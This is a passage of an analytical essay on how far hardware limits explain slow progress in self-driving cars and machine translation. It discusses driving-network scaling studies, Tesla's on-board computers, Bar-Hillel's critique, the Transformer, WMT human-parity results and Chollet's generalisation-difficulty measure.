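*DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, varied both the amount of data and the size of the network. It used up to 120 million examples of human driving and networks of 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With 21 million examples, the size of the network hardly mattered. With 42 million examples, larger networks did better up to 12 million parameters, and with all 120 million examples, they did better up to 94 million parameters. Beyond that size the loss stopped improving, and the largest networks began to fit the peculiarities of their training examples instead of learning to drive better.

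Data had a larger effect on safety than network size. Raising the number of examples from 2.2 million to 120 million cut the share of planned paths that ran into another road user by 80 per cent. Making a network 20 times larger, from 8 million to 163 million parameters, cut it by only 18 per cent. The 8-million-parameter network also steered a real car around double-parked vehicles in city traffic, taking less than 50 milliseconds per plan on one graphics card in the car.

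In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues, mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, studied a network that turns camera images into a path with no separate vision software. They trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. A network with 31 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours to match one with 18 million parameters trained on 8,192 hours. The smaller network soon gained little from more data. The researchers estimated that cutting its error by another 1 per cent would take 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5 per cent would take 273,000.

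But neither more data nor a larger planning component made these networks competent drivers. In simulated motorway driving with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road levelled off at about one kilometre once the network had trained on 256 hours of data, even though predictions on recordings kept improving.

Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to imitation. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so a network that copies them is trained on few examples of how to get back. Pomerleau had the same problem with ALVINN around 1990, and dealt with it by shifting the camera images sideways and adding the steering correction each shifted view needed. For this problem, a better training method matters more than a faster computer. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo's networks also imitated people and did improve in the simulator. Waymo's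 networks had five seconds of history and a clean list of nearby objects, while NVIDIA's had only the current images and speed, and simulated images never look quite like real ones.

### The size of the computer in the car

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong puts much of the blame for slow progress on the vehicle's own computer. The post is about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs, and its argument about cars runs roughly as follows:

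1. Developers can use huge networks during training, but the network that steers has to fit in the car.
2. Tesla's Hardware 4, the computer in its current cars, has 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, that is room for at most 32 billion parameters, with nothing left over for other software.
3. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses. If each is worth at least one parameter, the brain is about 4,700 times as large as the biggest network that fits.
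4. A smaller network needs more data to drive equally well, and some of its errors remain however much data it gets.
5. So each on-board computer puts a ceiling on reliability, and fully solving self-driving may take new hardware.

The 16 GB figure is for one chip. Hardware 4 has two, as Hardware 3 did, and using both would halve the gap to the brain. The post's author also admits that nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. Vision networks can save parameters by using one edge detector across the whole image, while the brain needs a separate copy for each location. The author thinks this changes little, because the early visual areas hold only a few per cent of the brain's synapses.

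Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post disputes, doubted in the comments that size is the obstacle. If it were, he argued, someone could let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and watching videos, then teach it to drive well in 30 hours, even if the program was too big to run in a car. He believes that no existing program could do this with any amount of compute.

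The author agreed that some ideas are missing, but still guessed that there was a 60 per cent chance that a scaled-up version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead. The car would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

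A developer could test part of the argument by putting a much larger computer in a research car. The post mentions servers with eight graphics cards and 1,128 GB of memory, the kind that run large language models. Such a server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about three times what an electric car needs to move at 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in Waymo's recordings. That is far too much power for a commercial product, but an experiment could tolerate it. If memory were the main obstacle, the larger computer should produce a much better driver, and the company would have a strong reason to show it to investors. No company seems to have given such a demonstration.

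### How fast the computer can read its own network

Memory also limits speed. To run a large network once, a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, because its fast internal storage holds only a small part of them. The number of runs per second therefore can't exceed the memory's bandwidth (the amount of data it delivers per second) divided by the size of the network:

runs per second ≤ bandwidth in GB/s ÷ network size in GB

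Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* gives Hardware 4 a memory bandwidth of about 224 GB/s. Visconti's *The HW3 ghost* (2026) gives 384 GB/s, but the lower figure is more common. At 224 GB/s, a network that filled all 16 GB of memory could run at most 224 ÷ 16 = 14 times a second.

Fourteen runs a second would be enough if each run produced a complete plan, but Waymo's networks predict eleven seconds of movement in 22 steps. Each step uses the part of the network that makes predictions, which holds four sevenths of the parameters. With a 16 GB network built this way, the chip would have to read about 208 GB for each plan, which would take 0.93 seconds. A car going 65 miles an hour travels 27 metres in that time. A network that uses fewer of its parameters at each step would be quicker, as would a system in which a small, fast network uses the output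 of a large, slow one.

A developer with spare computing power can also run a small network more times for each prediction. Baniodeh and colleagues had three networks of different sizes each produce between 8 and 1,024 possible futures, or samples, and reduced these to six representative ones. Extra samples improved the predictions, and a small network with many samples could compete with a larger one. But the benefit of adding samples shrank, and beyond a crossover point the larger network gave better predictions for the same number of operations. The best size therefore depends on how much the car can compute. Extra samples require little extra reading from memory, because a chip can work on many of them each time it reads the parameters.

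### Is the car's memory full?

Tesla's own network leaves most of the memory unused. Musk says the model that generates the car's actions has 3 billion parameters, according to UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, which relays a report by the website Electrek. The model takes up 1.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, or 3 GB at 8 bits. Other software needs memory too, but the 32-billion limit is clearly not what keeps this network small.

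Waymo's results also suggest that data will run short before memory does. The largest network in the study had 118 million parameters, which would take up 59 MB at 4 bits each. If the fitted exponents hold, a network of 32 billion parameters would be the best size only with at least 7,000 times the study's largest training compute and about 50 times as many examples. The trend was measured over only a factor of 100, so an extrapolation this large can't be taken literally, but it suggests that planners of this type are far from filling a car's memory.

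The post's author could reply that a planner of this type handles only part of driving. It gets a tidy list of objects, so it doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar sign or interpret a police officer's gesture. Those abilities may take far more parameters than predicting a cyclist's path. None of the three studies tests this.

Developers can also get more out of a small network by training it for longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. They pay for the extra training once, while a larger network would need a better computer in every car. In another method, called distillation, developers first train a large network and then train a small one to copy its answers. A recording shows only that a cyclist went straight on, while a large network might give an 80 per cent chance of going straight, 15 per cent of turning left and 5 per cent of stopping, which teaches the small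 network more from the same example. Waymo researchers published a version of this for predicting traffic in 2024. Distillation can bring a small network closer to the best performance its size allows, but it cannot raise that limit, because the best possible setting of the network's parameters is the same with or without distillation.

Every network of fixed size does have a ceiling on its reliability. But the post gives no reason to think this ceiling is too low for a taxi service, and Waymo's cars already drive without supervisors, using computers that fit inside them. The comparison with the brain doesn't show where the ceiling is either, because people use their synapses for much more than driving.

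### What new hardware changed

Tesla has told buyers since October 2016 that their cars need only new software to drive themselves. Elektroniktidningen's *Halva Teslas flotta klarar inte självkörning* counts three generations of computer that proved inadequate. Tesla replaced the first two, Hardware 2 and 2.5, with Hardware 3. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Hardware 3 would need replacing too, and in April 2026 he said that it "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, as Futurism's *Elon Musk Admits He Lied to Tesla Customers' Faces for Years* reports. About 4 million cars have Hardware 3. By April 2026 they were limited to version 12.6.4 of the driving software, while newer cars ran version 14.3, according to ZDNet Korea's *테슬라 "HW3 탑재 차량은 '무인 자율주행' 지원 불가"...소비자 반발* (2026).

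Musk blamed memory bandwidth. In 2019, Tesla had announced 68 GB/s for each Hardware 3 chip, a little under a third of Hardware 4's figure. On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders that the real figure was about an eighth of Hardware 4's, and attributed the shortfall to a flaw in a part of the chip that another company had designed. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) calculates the real figure as about 28 GB/s. The table applies the bandwidth formula to the 3-billion-parameter network and to the largest network that would fit in Hardware 4.

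| Network | Hardware 3 as announced (68 GB/s) | Hardware 3 in practice (28 GB/s) | Hardware 4 (224 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters at 4 bits | 45 runs per second | 19 | 149 |
| 3 billion parameters at 8 bits | 23 | 9 | 75 |
| 32 billion parameters at 4 bits | does not fit | does not fit | 14 |

These are upper limits, and other software has to share the bandwidth. At 8 bits, Hardware 3 would fall short of ten runs a second even if no other software used the memory, so Musk's explanation is plausible. The Hardware 3 case is the closest recorded example of running new methods on an old computer, but it is not a clean experiment, because the cars also have older cameras and the claim comes from a company that their owners are suing. It shows at most that Tesla's present network is too demanding for Hardware 3, which might still be able to run a different one.

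With Hardware 4, by contrast, the driving improved while the computer stayed roughly the same. Tesla began fitting it in 2023, and its robotaxis use it. Elektroniktidningen reported that in April 2026 only 13 of the 45 robotaxis in Austin had driven without an employee on board, and that the fleet was still stopping needlessly at railway crossings and blocking junctions. By August the employees appeared to be gone. Hardware 4 had been on the road for about three years by then, so in the last part of the delay Tesla was waiting for better software and training.

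Tesla has not yet released unsupervised driving to private owners. Centrum.cz's *Tesla dá svůj nejvýkonnější čip robotům. Řidičům podle Muska stačí starší hardware* (2026) points out that Tesla has not shown that ordinary cars with Hardware 4 can drive safely unsupervised, and that version 15 of the software still requires an attentive driver. Tesla claims that this version handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, but has not said what it is comparing it with. In April the company planned to release unsupervised driving to owners in the fourth quarter of 2026 or later. By October it was promising the release for 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

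The next chip, AI5, would ease the memory limit considerably. Tom's Hardware lists it with 96 GB, enough for 192 billion 4-bit parameters, and 40 times the performance of Hardware 4. Musk now claims about 10 times the raw computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw* (2026). But Tesla's cars won't get AI5 for now. On 22 November Musk said that it would go into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that Hardware 4, which he calls AI4, was "enough to solve superhuman driving". Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026) reports that rising memory prices have roughly doubled the cost of Hardware 4. Musk also mentioned AI4.5, an intermediate chip with 24 GB, but The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reports, citing two unnamed people, that Tesla has scrapped it.

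Musk once said much the same about Hardware 3, so his word is weak evidence, and how Tesla uses the computer is better evidence. Version 15 runs a separate network of about a billion parameters that draws a live picture of the car's surroundings on the screen. This network occupies half of one of the three accelerators on the second chip. If Tesla's cars drove badly for lack of computing power, the company would be unlikely to use that much of it on a display, though Musk admits that the picture lags because computing power is limited.

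Waymo publishes little about its computers, and it has changed the sensors and software along with them in each new generation of equipment, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of a faster chip. The minivans that opened its public service in 2020 carried the fourth generation. The fifth, on Jaguar cars, had 29 cameras and five lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. The sixth has 13 cameras and four lidars. Still, a car could clearly carry enough computing power for driverless taxi rides in one mapped suburb more than two years before Hardware 4 existed. Lidar and detailed maps probably helped, because they supply distances and road layouts that Tesla's network has to work out from camera images.

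## Translation as a test of the hardware account

Unlike the software in a car, a translation program can run in a data centre, and most readers would wait a minute for a good translation. Weak computers could therefore delay translation mainly by making good programs impossible to train. The field also produced an early and unusually clear argument that faster computers would not help.

### The box in the pen

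The argument came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who in 1951 had become the first person to work full-time on machine translation. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagined a story in which a boy finds his lost toy box. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure where small children play, and most other languages have a different word for each. In outline he argued:

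1. To translate the sentence, a translator must work out which kind of pen the writer means.
2. The surrounding text does not say. Readers work it out because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
3. A machine therefore needs facts about the world as well as a dictionary and a grammar.
4. Nobody can give a machine all these facts, because people know infinitely many of them.
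5. Sentences of this kind will keep turning up, so a person has to check what the machine produces.

He concluded that fully automatic translation of human quality was out of reach for the foreseeable future.

The infinitely many facts include those that people infer when they need them. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might draw the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it draw them when a person would. He was less sure how often the problem arises, and accepted that some scientific articles might contain no sentence that posed it. But even if such sentences were only occasional, a service promising human quality would have to employ an editor. He also warned that the last 20 per cent of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80.

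Bar-Hillel (1962) added that, despite the progress in hardware, programming and linguistics, machine output would never approach the work of qualified translators, even on scientific texts. He described this as the view of a small but growing minority, some of whom thought only a radical change of approach could rescue the field.

*Language and Machines* (1966), the report after which most American funding ended, gave more practical evidence. It came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), one of whose members, Anthony Oettinger (1963), had already endorsed the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique. The report cited a test in which people who read Russian physics articles in unedited machine translation were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. It also printed four programs' translations of the same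 article on space biology. One listed "wheat, peas, onion/bow, the pine tree" among the plants in an experiment, because the Russian word *luk* means both onion and bow. Another turned cells of various tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Bar-Hillel's "pen" example posed the same problem, which human readers solve by knowing facts such as that bows do not grow from seeds.

Hutchins (1996) observed that people often forget or misunderstand what the ALPAC report said. ALPAC thought a quick breakthrough very unlikely, but it did not call machine translation impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who expected fully automatic translation to work one day. Yngve thought the field had reached a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand what it was translating. He expected advances in computers to make machine translation cheap if anyone got past the barrier, but getting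 past it required knowledge that the field lacked. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, added that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive", and that researchers met the real problems only when they worked with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

### From rules to counting

Hand-written rules had several decades to profit from faster computers, so they offer a real case of old methods running on new machines. In a US government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation in 2005, the rule-based program Systran, whose founder had worked on the Georgetown project, scored about 11 out of 100 on a measure called BLEU. Google's statistical system scored about 51. BLEU compares a program's output with human translations of the same text. It takes the share p<sub>1</sub> of the output's single words that also occur in a human version, does the same for sequences of two,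 three and four words, and combines the results:

BLEU = 100 × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup> × a penalty for output that is too short

Matching shares of 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2 for sequences of one, two, three and four words give a BLEU score of 37 if the length is right. BLEU underrates rule-based programs, because their wording rarely matches a person's even when the meaning is correct. But even after decades of faster hardware, these programs did not translate nearly as well as people. They lacked knowledge that nobody had managed to write down, as Bar-Hillel had argued.

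IBM's group replaced the rules with probabilities. For a French sentence f, its program looked for the English sentence e that had the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English. The program estimated it from counts of short word sequences. P(f | e) is the probability that f is the French version of e. The program estimated this from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. Peter Brown and his IBM colleagues reported in 1990 that 35 of 73 test translations were acceptable.

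The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested statistical methods in 1949, but researchers soon dropped them and gave theoretical reasons for doing so. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) devoted a section to the "overestimation of statistics". Brown and colleagues at IBM thought that the true obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and pointed out that computers had become 100,000 times faster since 1950. Their explanation is convincing, because a method that consists of counting is useless on a machine that cannot hold the text.

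Counting also offered a way to translate without the encyclopedia. In French a playpen is a *parc* and a writing pen a *stylo*. People presumably write about boxes in playpens more often than about boxes in writing pens, so a program that has counted words in enough French text may choose *parc* without storing any facts about sizes. But the method is unreliable. Bar-Hillel had noted that a program guided by related words would go wrong on "The inkstand was in the pen", because inkstands are associated with writing pens.

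Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google took counting word sequences about as far as it could go in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). They counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text, which took 1,500 machines a day. Their translations from Arabic improved by roughly half a BLEU point with each doubling of news text, but by only about 0.15 points per doubling when they added general web pages. At that rate, five more points would take 33 doublings, or nearly nine billion times as much text. With enough data, a crude formula for rare sequences, which they named Stupid Backoff, did almost as well as the best formula then known. Up to this point data and compute had mattered more than refinement, but more counting now improved translations very little, and a program limited to five words at a time could not use a clue from two sentences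 earlier.

### Neural networks, in 1997 and 2014

In 1997 two Spanish research groups proposed neural networks that read a sentence in one language and wrote it out in another. Philipp Koehn, in his textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* (2017), finds their designs strikingly similar to those that succeeded almost twenty years later. He writes that the designs needed far more computation than the computers of the time could provide, so the groups could train them only on toy examples and the idea fell out of use. This is the best case for the hardware account in translation, because the method mostly had to wait for faster computers.

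The method returned in 2014, when Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained networks with 384 million parameters, each for about ten days on eight graphics cards. Five of these networks together scored 34.8 on English to French, against 33.3 for a statistical system. Each network had to encode the whole source sentence as 8,000 numbers before producing any of the translation. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck with attention, which gives the network access to every source word as it generates each word of the translation. Attention improved translation on the hardware of the day. Google launched its first neural translation service in 2016. Training it for one language pair took about six days on 96 graphics cards, and in human comparisons it made 60 per cent fewer errors than the statistical system it replaced.

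Neural translation performed very poorly when it had little training data. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Rebecca Knowles used BLEU scores to compare it with statistical translation from English to Spanish.

| Training text | Statistical system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million words | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million words | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million words | 28.4 | 31.1 |

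Neural networks overtake statistical systems once they have enough text, a crossover like the one in the invented example of the road junctions. How much text they need also depends on researchers' skill in choosing settings. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed in 2019 that neural networks with settings chosen for small amounts of data overtake statistical systems with far less text than Koehn and Knowles had needed.

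### Better translations from fewer operations

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier translation networks were mostly recurrent, working through a sentence one word after another. The Transformer relies on attention and can process all the words of a training sentence at once. The paper gives the training compute for the English-to-German systems it compares, including ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined to choose each word.

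| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 network, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Facebook's convolutional network, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Transformer, smaller version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, larger version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The smaller Transformer beat the best ensemble with about a 23rd of the training compute. This figure is rough because Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying the training time by the number of graphics cards and the estimated speed of each card. The smaller Transformer trained for 12 hours on eight cards, each running at an estimated 9.5 trillion operations a second.

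Training the translation network took about seven times as much computation as training AlexNet, so thirteen graphics cards of the kind used for AlexNet in 2012 could have trained it in about a week. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, at a trillion operations a second, would have needed 38 days if it could have kept all its processors busy. Once trained, the network needs roughly three billion operations to translate a 25-word sentence, which would have taken half a minute on a good workstation of the mid-1990s. Between 2012 and 2017, then, the hardware was sufficient to build this system, but nobody had the design. Hardware mattered more for finding the design, because the team trained many variants before settling on one, and cheap computing made each attempt quicker.

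The factor of 23 also overstates what the design contributed, because it comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which uses much more compute to gain about a point of BLEU. The smaller Transformer used about a third of the compute of the single convolutional network, which scored 25.16. In 2018 Mia Chen and colleagues at Google took a recurrent network and added several of the Transformer's other techniques, such as keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The modified network scored 28.5 on the same test, slightly more than the larger Transformer in their comparison. At this scale, much of the improvement came from techniques that also worked in the older design.

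The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. A graphics card does thousands of multiplications at once, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity idle because it has to process the words of a sentence one at a time. The Transformer also improves more with additional computation. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues studied this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), using networks that predict text rather than translate it. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small networks one at a time, those innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. They then trained recurrent networks and Transformers with increasing amounts of compute, and found that the Transformer's loss fell more steeply.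 When they extrapolated to the largest training runs, the switch to the Transformer accounted for most of the efficiency gain.

Suppose that two designs start out equal, and that the reducible part of the loss then falls as C<sup>−a</sup> for the old design and C<sup>−b</sup> for the new one, where C is the compute relative to the starting point. To match the new design at C, the old one needs C<sup>b/a</sup>, or C<sup>b/a − 1</sup> times as much compute. If b is a quarter larger than a, the old design needs 10 times as much compute when C is 10,000 and 100 times as much when C is 100 million. The value of the new idea therefore depends on how much compute is available. However, this is a long extrapolation, and nobody has trained a recurrent network at the largest scale to check it.

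### How the encyclopedia got written

Because Transformers could use so much compute, developers began to train them on almost any text they could find, not just translated sentences. These large language models, trained mainly to predict the next word, could also translate. They overturned Bar-Hillel's premise that nobody could give a machine enough knowledge of the world.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of such knowledge in 2011. In one of its puzzles, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program has to say what "it" refers to. A translator into French has to answer the same question, because the pronoun is *il* for a trophy and *elle* for a suitcase. As with the box and the pen, the answer depends on relative size. By 2019, a network trained on ordinary text and then on tens of thousands of similar puzzles solved about 90 per cent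 of Levesque's puzzles.

Nobody had listed the facts for the network. It learned what it needed from texts by people who know how big suitcases are, and it works out an answer when a sentence requires one, much as Bar-Hillel said people do about chairs. Counting five-word sequences on a faster computer would not have achieved this, because sequences that short cannot carry the information. The 1997 networks could not have achieved it on the computers of their time either. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write that knowledge down.

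### Forecasts that outlived their measure

Behnam Ghorbani and colleagues at Google measured scaling laws for neural translation in 2021. As they enlarged their English-to-German networks, the loss fell along a power curve towards a floor, as it later did for Waymo's driving networks. BLEU scores also improved with size when the English test sentences had been translated from German. When the test sentences were originally written in English, as is normally the case for people translating into German, the loss kept falling but BLEU stopped improving after a certain size.

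In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald and colleagues had already used the historical trend to forecast how much computation better translation would need. They measured English-to-French error as 100 minus the BLEU score. The error then stood at 54.4 per cent, after training runs of about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. By their more optimistic formula, reducing it to 30 per cent would take 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take 10<sup>52</sup>. They inferred that progress would become unaffordable without more efficient methods.

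The forecast's arithmetic remains untested, since the largest language models of 2025 used perhaps 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, far short of 10<sup>32</sup>. But the forecast was wrong about translation. Programs reached the level of professional translators for several language pairs while the error in BLEU stayed well above 30 per cent, because there are many good ways to translate a sentence and even an excellent translation matches only part of someone else's wording.

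The human translations also contain mistakes. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined 288 English-to-German passages that had an error-free translation, and found that the human translation used for scoring contained an error in 215 of them. Among those 215, people tended to give slightly lower marks to passages that scored higher on simple text matching. Such a score can measure how close a program comes to one translator's wording, but not whether it has become better than that translator.

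### What "human parity" measures

The main comparison of translation programs takes place at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. In 2025 professional translators marked the errors in each program's output and usually gave each passage a score out of 100. For 15 of the 16 language pairs, they also marked a professional's translation of the same text. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results that vary widely by language.

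| Language pair | Human translation | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The human translation came first on its own in five pairs: the three at the top of the table, English to Egyptian Arabic, and Japanese to Chinese. It tied for first in English to Korean, and at least one program did better in the other nine pairs. Google's general language model Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs.

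Microsoft researchers had claimed "human parity" for Chinese-to-English news as early as 2018. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. The result depends on who the raters are, what they see and how many passages they read. A small test can miss a real difference. The Microsoft raters saw single sentences. Later that year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed whole documents to professional translators, who preferred the human versions.

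Parity also depends on which human translation the program has to match. Kim and colleagues examined the human translations in three earlier WMT campaigns. These ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs examined from 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19 and 87 per cent of the human-translated passages contained an error. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's translators are professionals, but their work may not get the checking that a published or legally certified translation gets. "Better than human" means little in the Maasai result, because both scores are very poor and the raters hardly agreed.

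Paid online raters also tend to mark down non-literal human translations and favour literal machine ones, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between annotators varies substantially with the marking scheme, the language pair and the type of text. For the 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare translations of the same text directly, and to have people judge nearly all the programs instead of first eliminating some by automatic score.

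A claim of parity therefore means that particular raters found no more fault with the program's translations of particular texts than with one translator's work. That is an achievement, and users probably get this quality for news and everyday messages in widely spoken languages. But parity is weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes, because an average can hide them.

### What still fails

Icelandic has about 400,000 speakers, so there is little text to train on. In Icelandic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored ten points below the human translation, the next-best program scored 19 points below it, and a model with 8 billion parameters got a score of only 10.5. The lack of data is probably the cause. Training on a lot of text in other languages seems to make up for part of it, so compute helps too.

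Google reported in 2024 that a model given a grammar book for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers, translated the language about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues then showed that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences, and hardly any from its explanations of the grammar. Models of that generation therefore needed examples even when their input included the rules.

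Compute used to limit the translation of long documents. Attention compares every word with every other, so a text 100 times as long requires 10,000 times as many comparisons, but current models can process a whole novel. In 2024 Ziqian Peng, Rachel Bawden and François Yvon tested two translation systems on texts of up to several thousand tokens. Quality fell as the texts got longer, and sentences near the beginning were translated better than later ones. The systems could process the texts, so a lack of compute did not cause the decline. Training data is a plausible cause, because human translations are more plentiful as separate sentences than as complete documents. The newest models may do better, but WMT's scores are a poor check because its raters mostly score one passage at a time.

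Literature got the highest marks of any kind of text in 2025, with the best program scoring 98.3 from English to Chinese. This surprised Kocmi and colleagues, who gave reasons for caution. The English text was two chapters of one amateur story, which, unlike the news articles, they had not selected for difficulty. Raters who count errors may also give full marks to a translation that loses the author's voice. Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* that the translator of a novel needs imagination and some creative ability, and counting errors measures neither. WMT's scores are not enough to tell whether programs fall short here, but if they do, the gap is probably in understanding what the author was trying to do.

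The clearest remaining failures resemble Bar-Hillel's sentence. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that people can translate but that at least eight of ten leading programs got wrong. One sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, which implies that they are men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for a female nurse. On a selection of 911 examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the benchmark's requirements for a correct translation in about 40 per cent of cases and Google Translate in less than 4 per cent. These figures don't measure performance on ordinary text, because the benchmark includes only examples that most of the programs got wrong.

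When Zouhar and colleagues showed the rules to the models before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.2 to 89.8 per cent. Some rules supply the answer, for instance that *babka* means a pastry. But the models need no new facts to infer that holders of a men's record are men, so in cases like this they have the knowledge and fail to use it. People also overlook such things. Raters who had not seen the rules scored the human translations only slightly above Gemini's, at 81 against 77, but once they had read the rules the gap widened to 91 against 68.

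Using more computation during translation is one possible remedy. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models write several candidate translations for each passage and then vote on them in pairs. On the 2025 test texts, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. Voting can only help if at least one candidate avoids the mistake and the voting models detect the difference. When Zouhar and colleagues asked models to write their own checking rules before translating, the pass rate rose only from 7.2 to 12.9 per cent. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about two to three times as often as the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but the two models differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to compute.

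## Generalisation difficulty: when practice does not contain the answer

Translation programs do badly in Icelandic because they were trained on little Icelandic text, and a faster computer does not supply more. Driving may have the same problem, because a car sometimes meets roads unlike any in its training, where what it learned elsewhere may not apply. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to define how much of a task the practice for it does not cover.

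### How much of the answer is missing

Chollet's measure compares two programs. One is the shortest program that does the task well enough in the final test. The other is the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations. The generalisation difficulty (GD) is the fraction of the first program that would still be missing if someone already had the second:

GD<sup>θ</sup><sub>T,C</sub> = H(Sol<sup>θ</sup><sub>T</sub> | TrainSol<sup>opt</sup><sub>T,C</sub>) ÷ H(Sol<sup>θ</sup><sub>T</sub>)

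T is the task, θ is the level of skill required, and C is the curriculum, or training situations. Sol is the first program and TrainSol the second. H(x) is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, and H(x | y) is the number of bits needed to describe x when y is already available. If the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits and the best training-time program supplies all but 100 of them, the generalisation difficulty is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. It is 0 if the training-time program passes the test unchanged, and 1 if that program doesn't help.

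Nobody can calculate the exact value. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Finding a short program therefore gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest. Because the measure divides one such length by another, an estimate of it can be too high or too low.

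A fraction also doesn't show how much information is missing. It is 0.1 both for a 1,000-bit solution with 100 bits missing and for a million-bit solution with 100,000 missing. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the information that the data provide from the information needed to generalise well.

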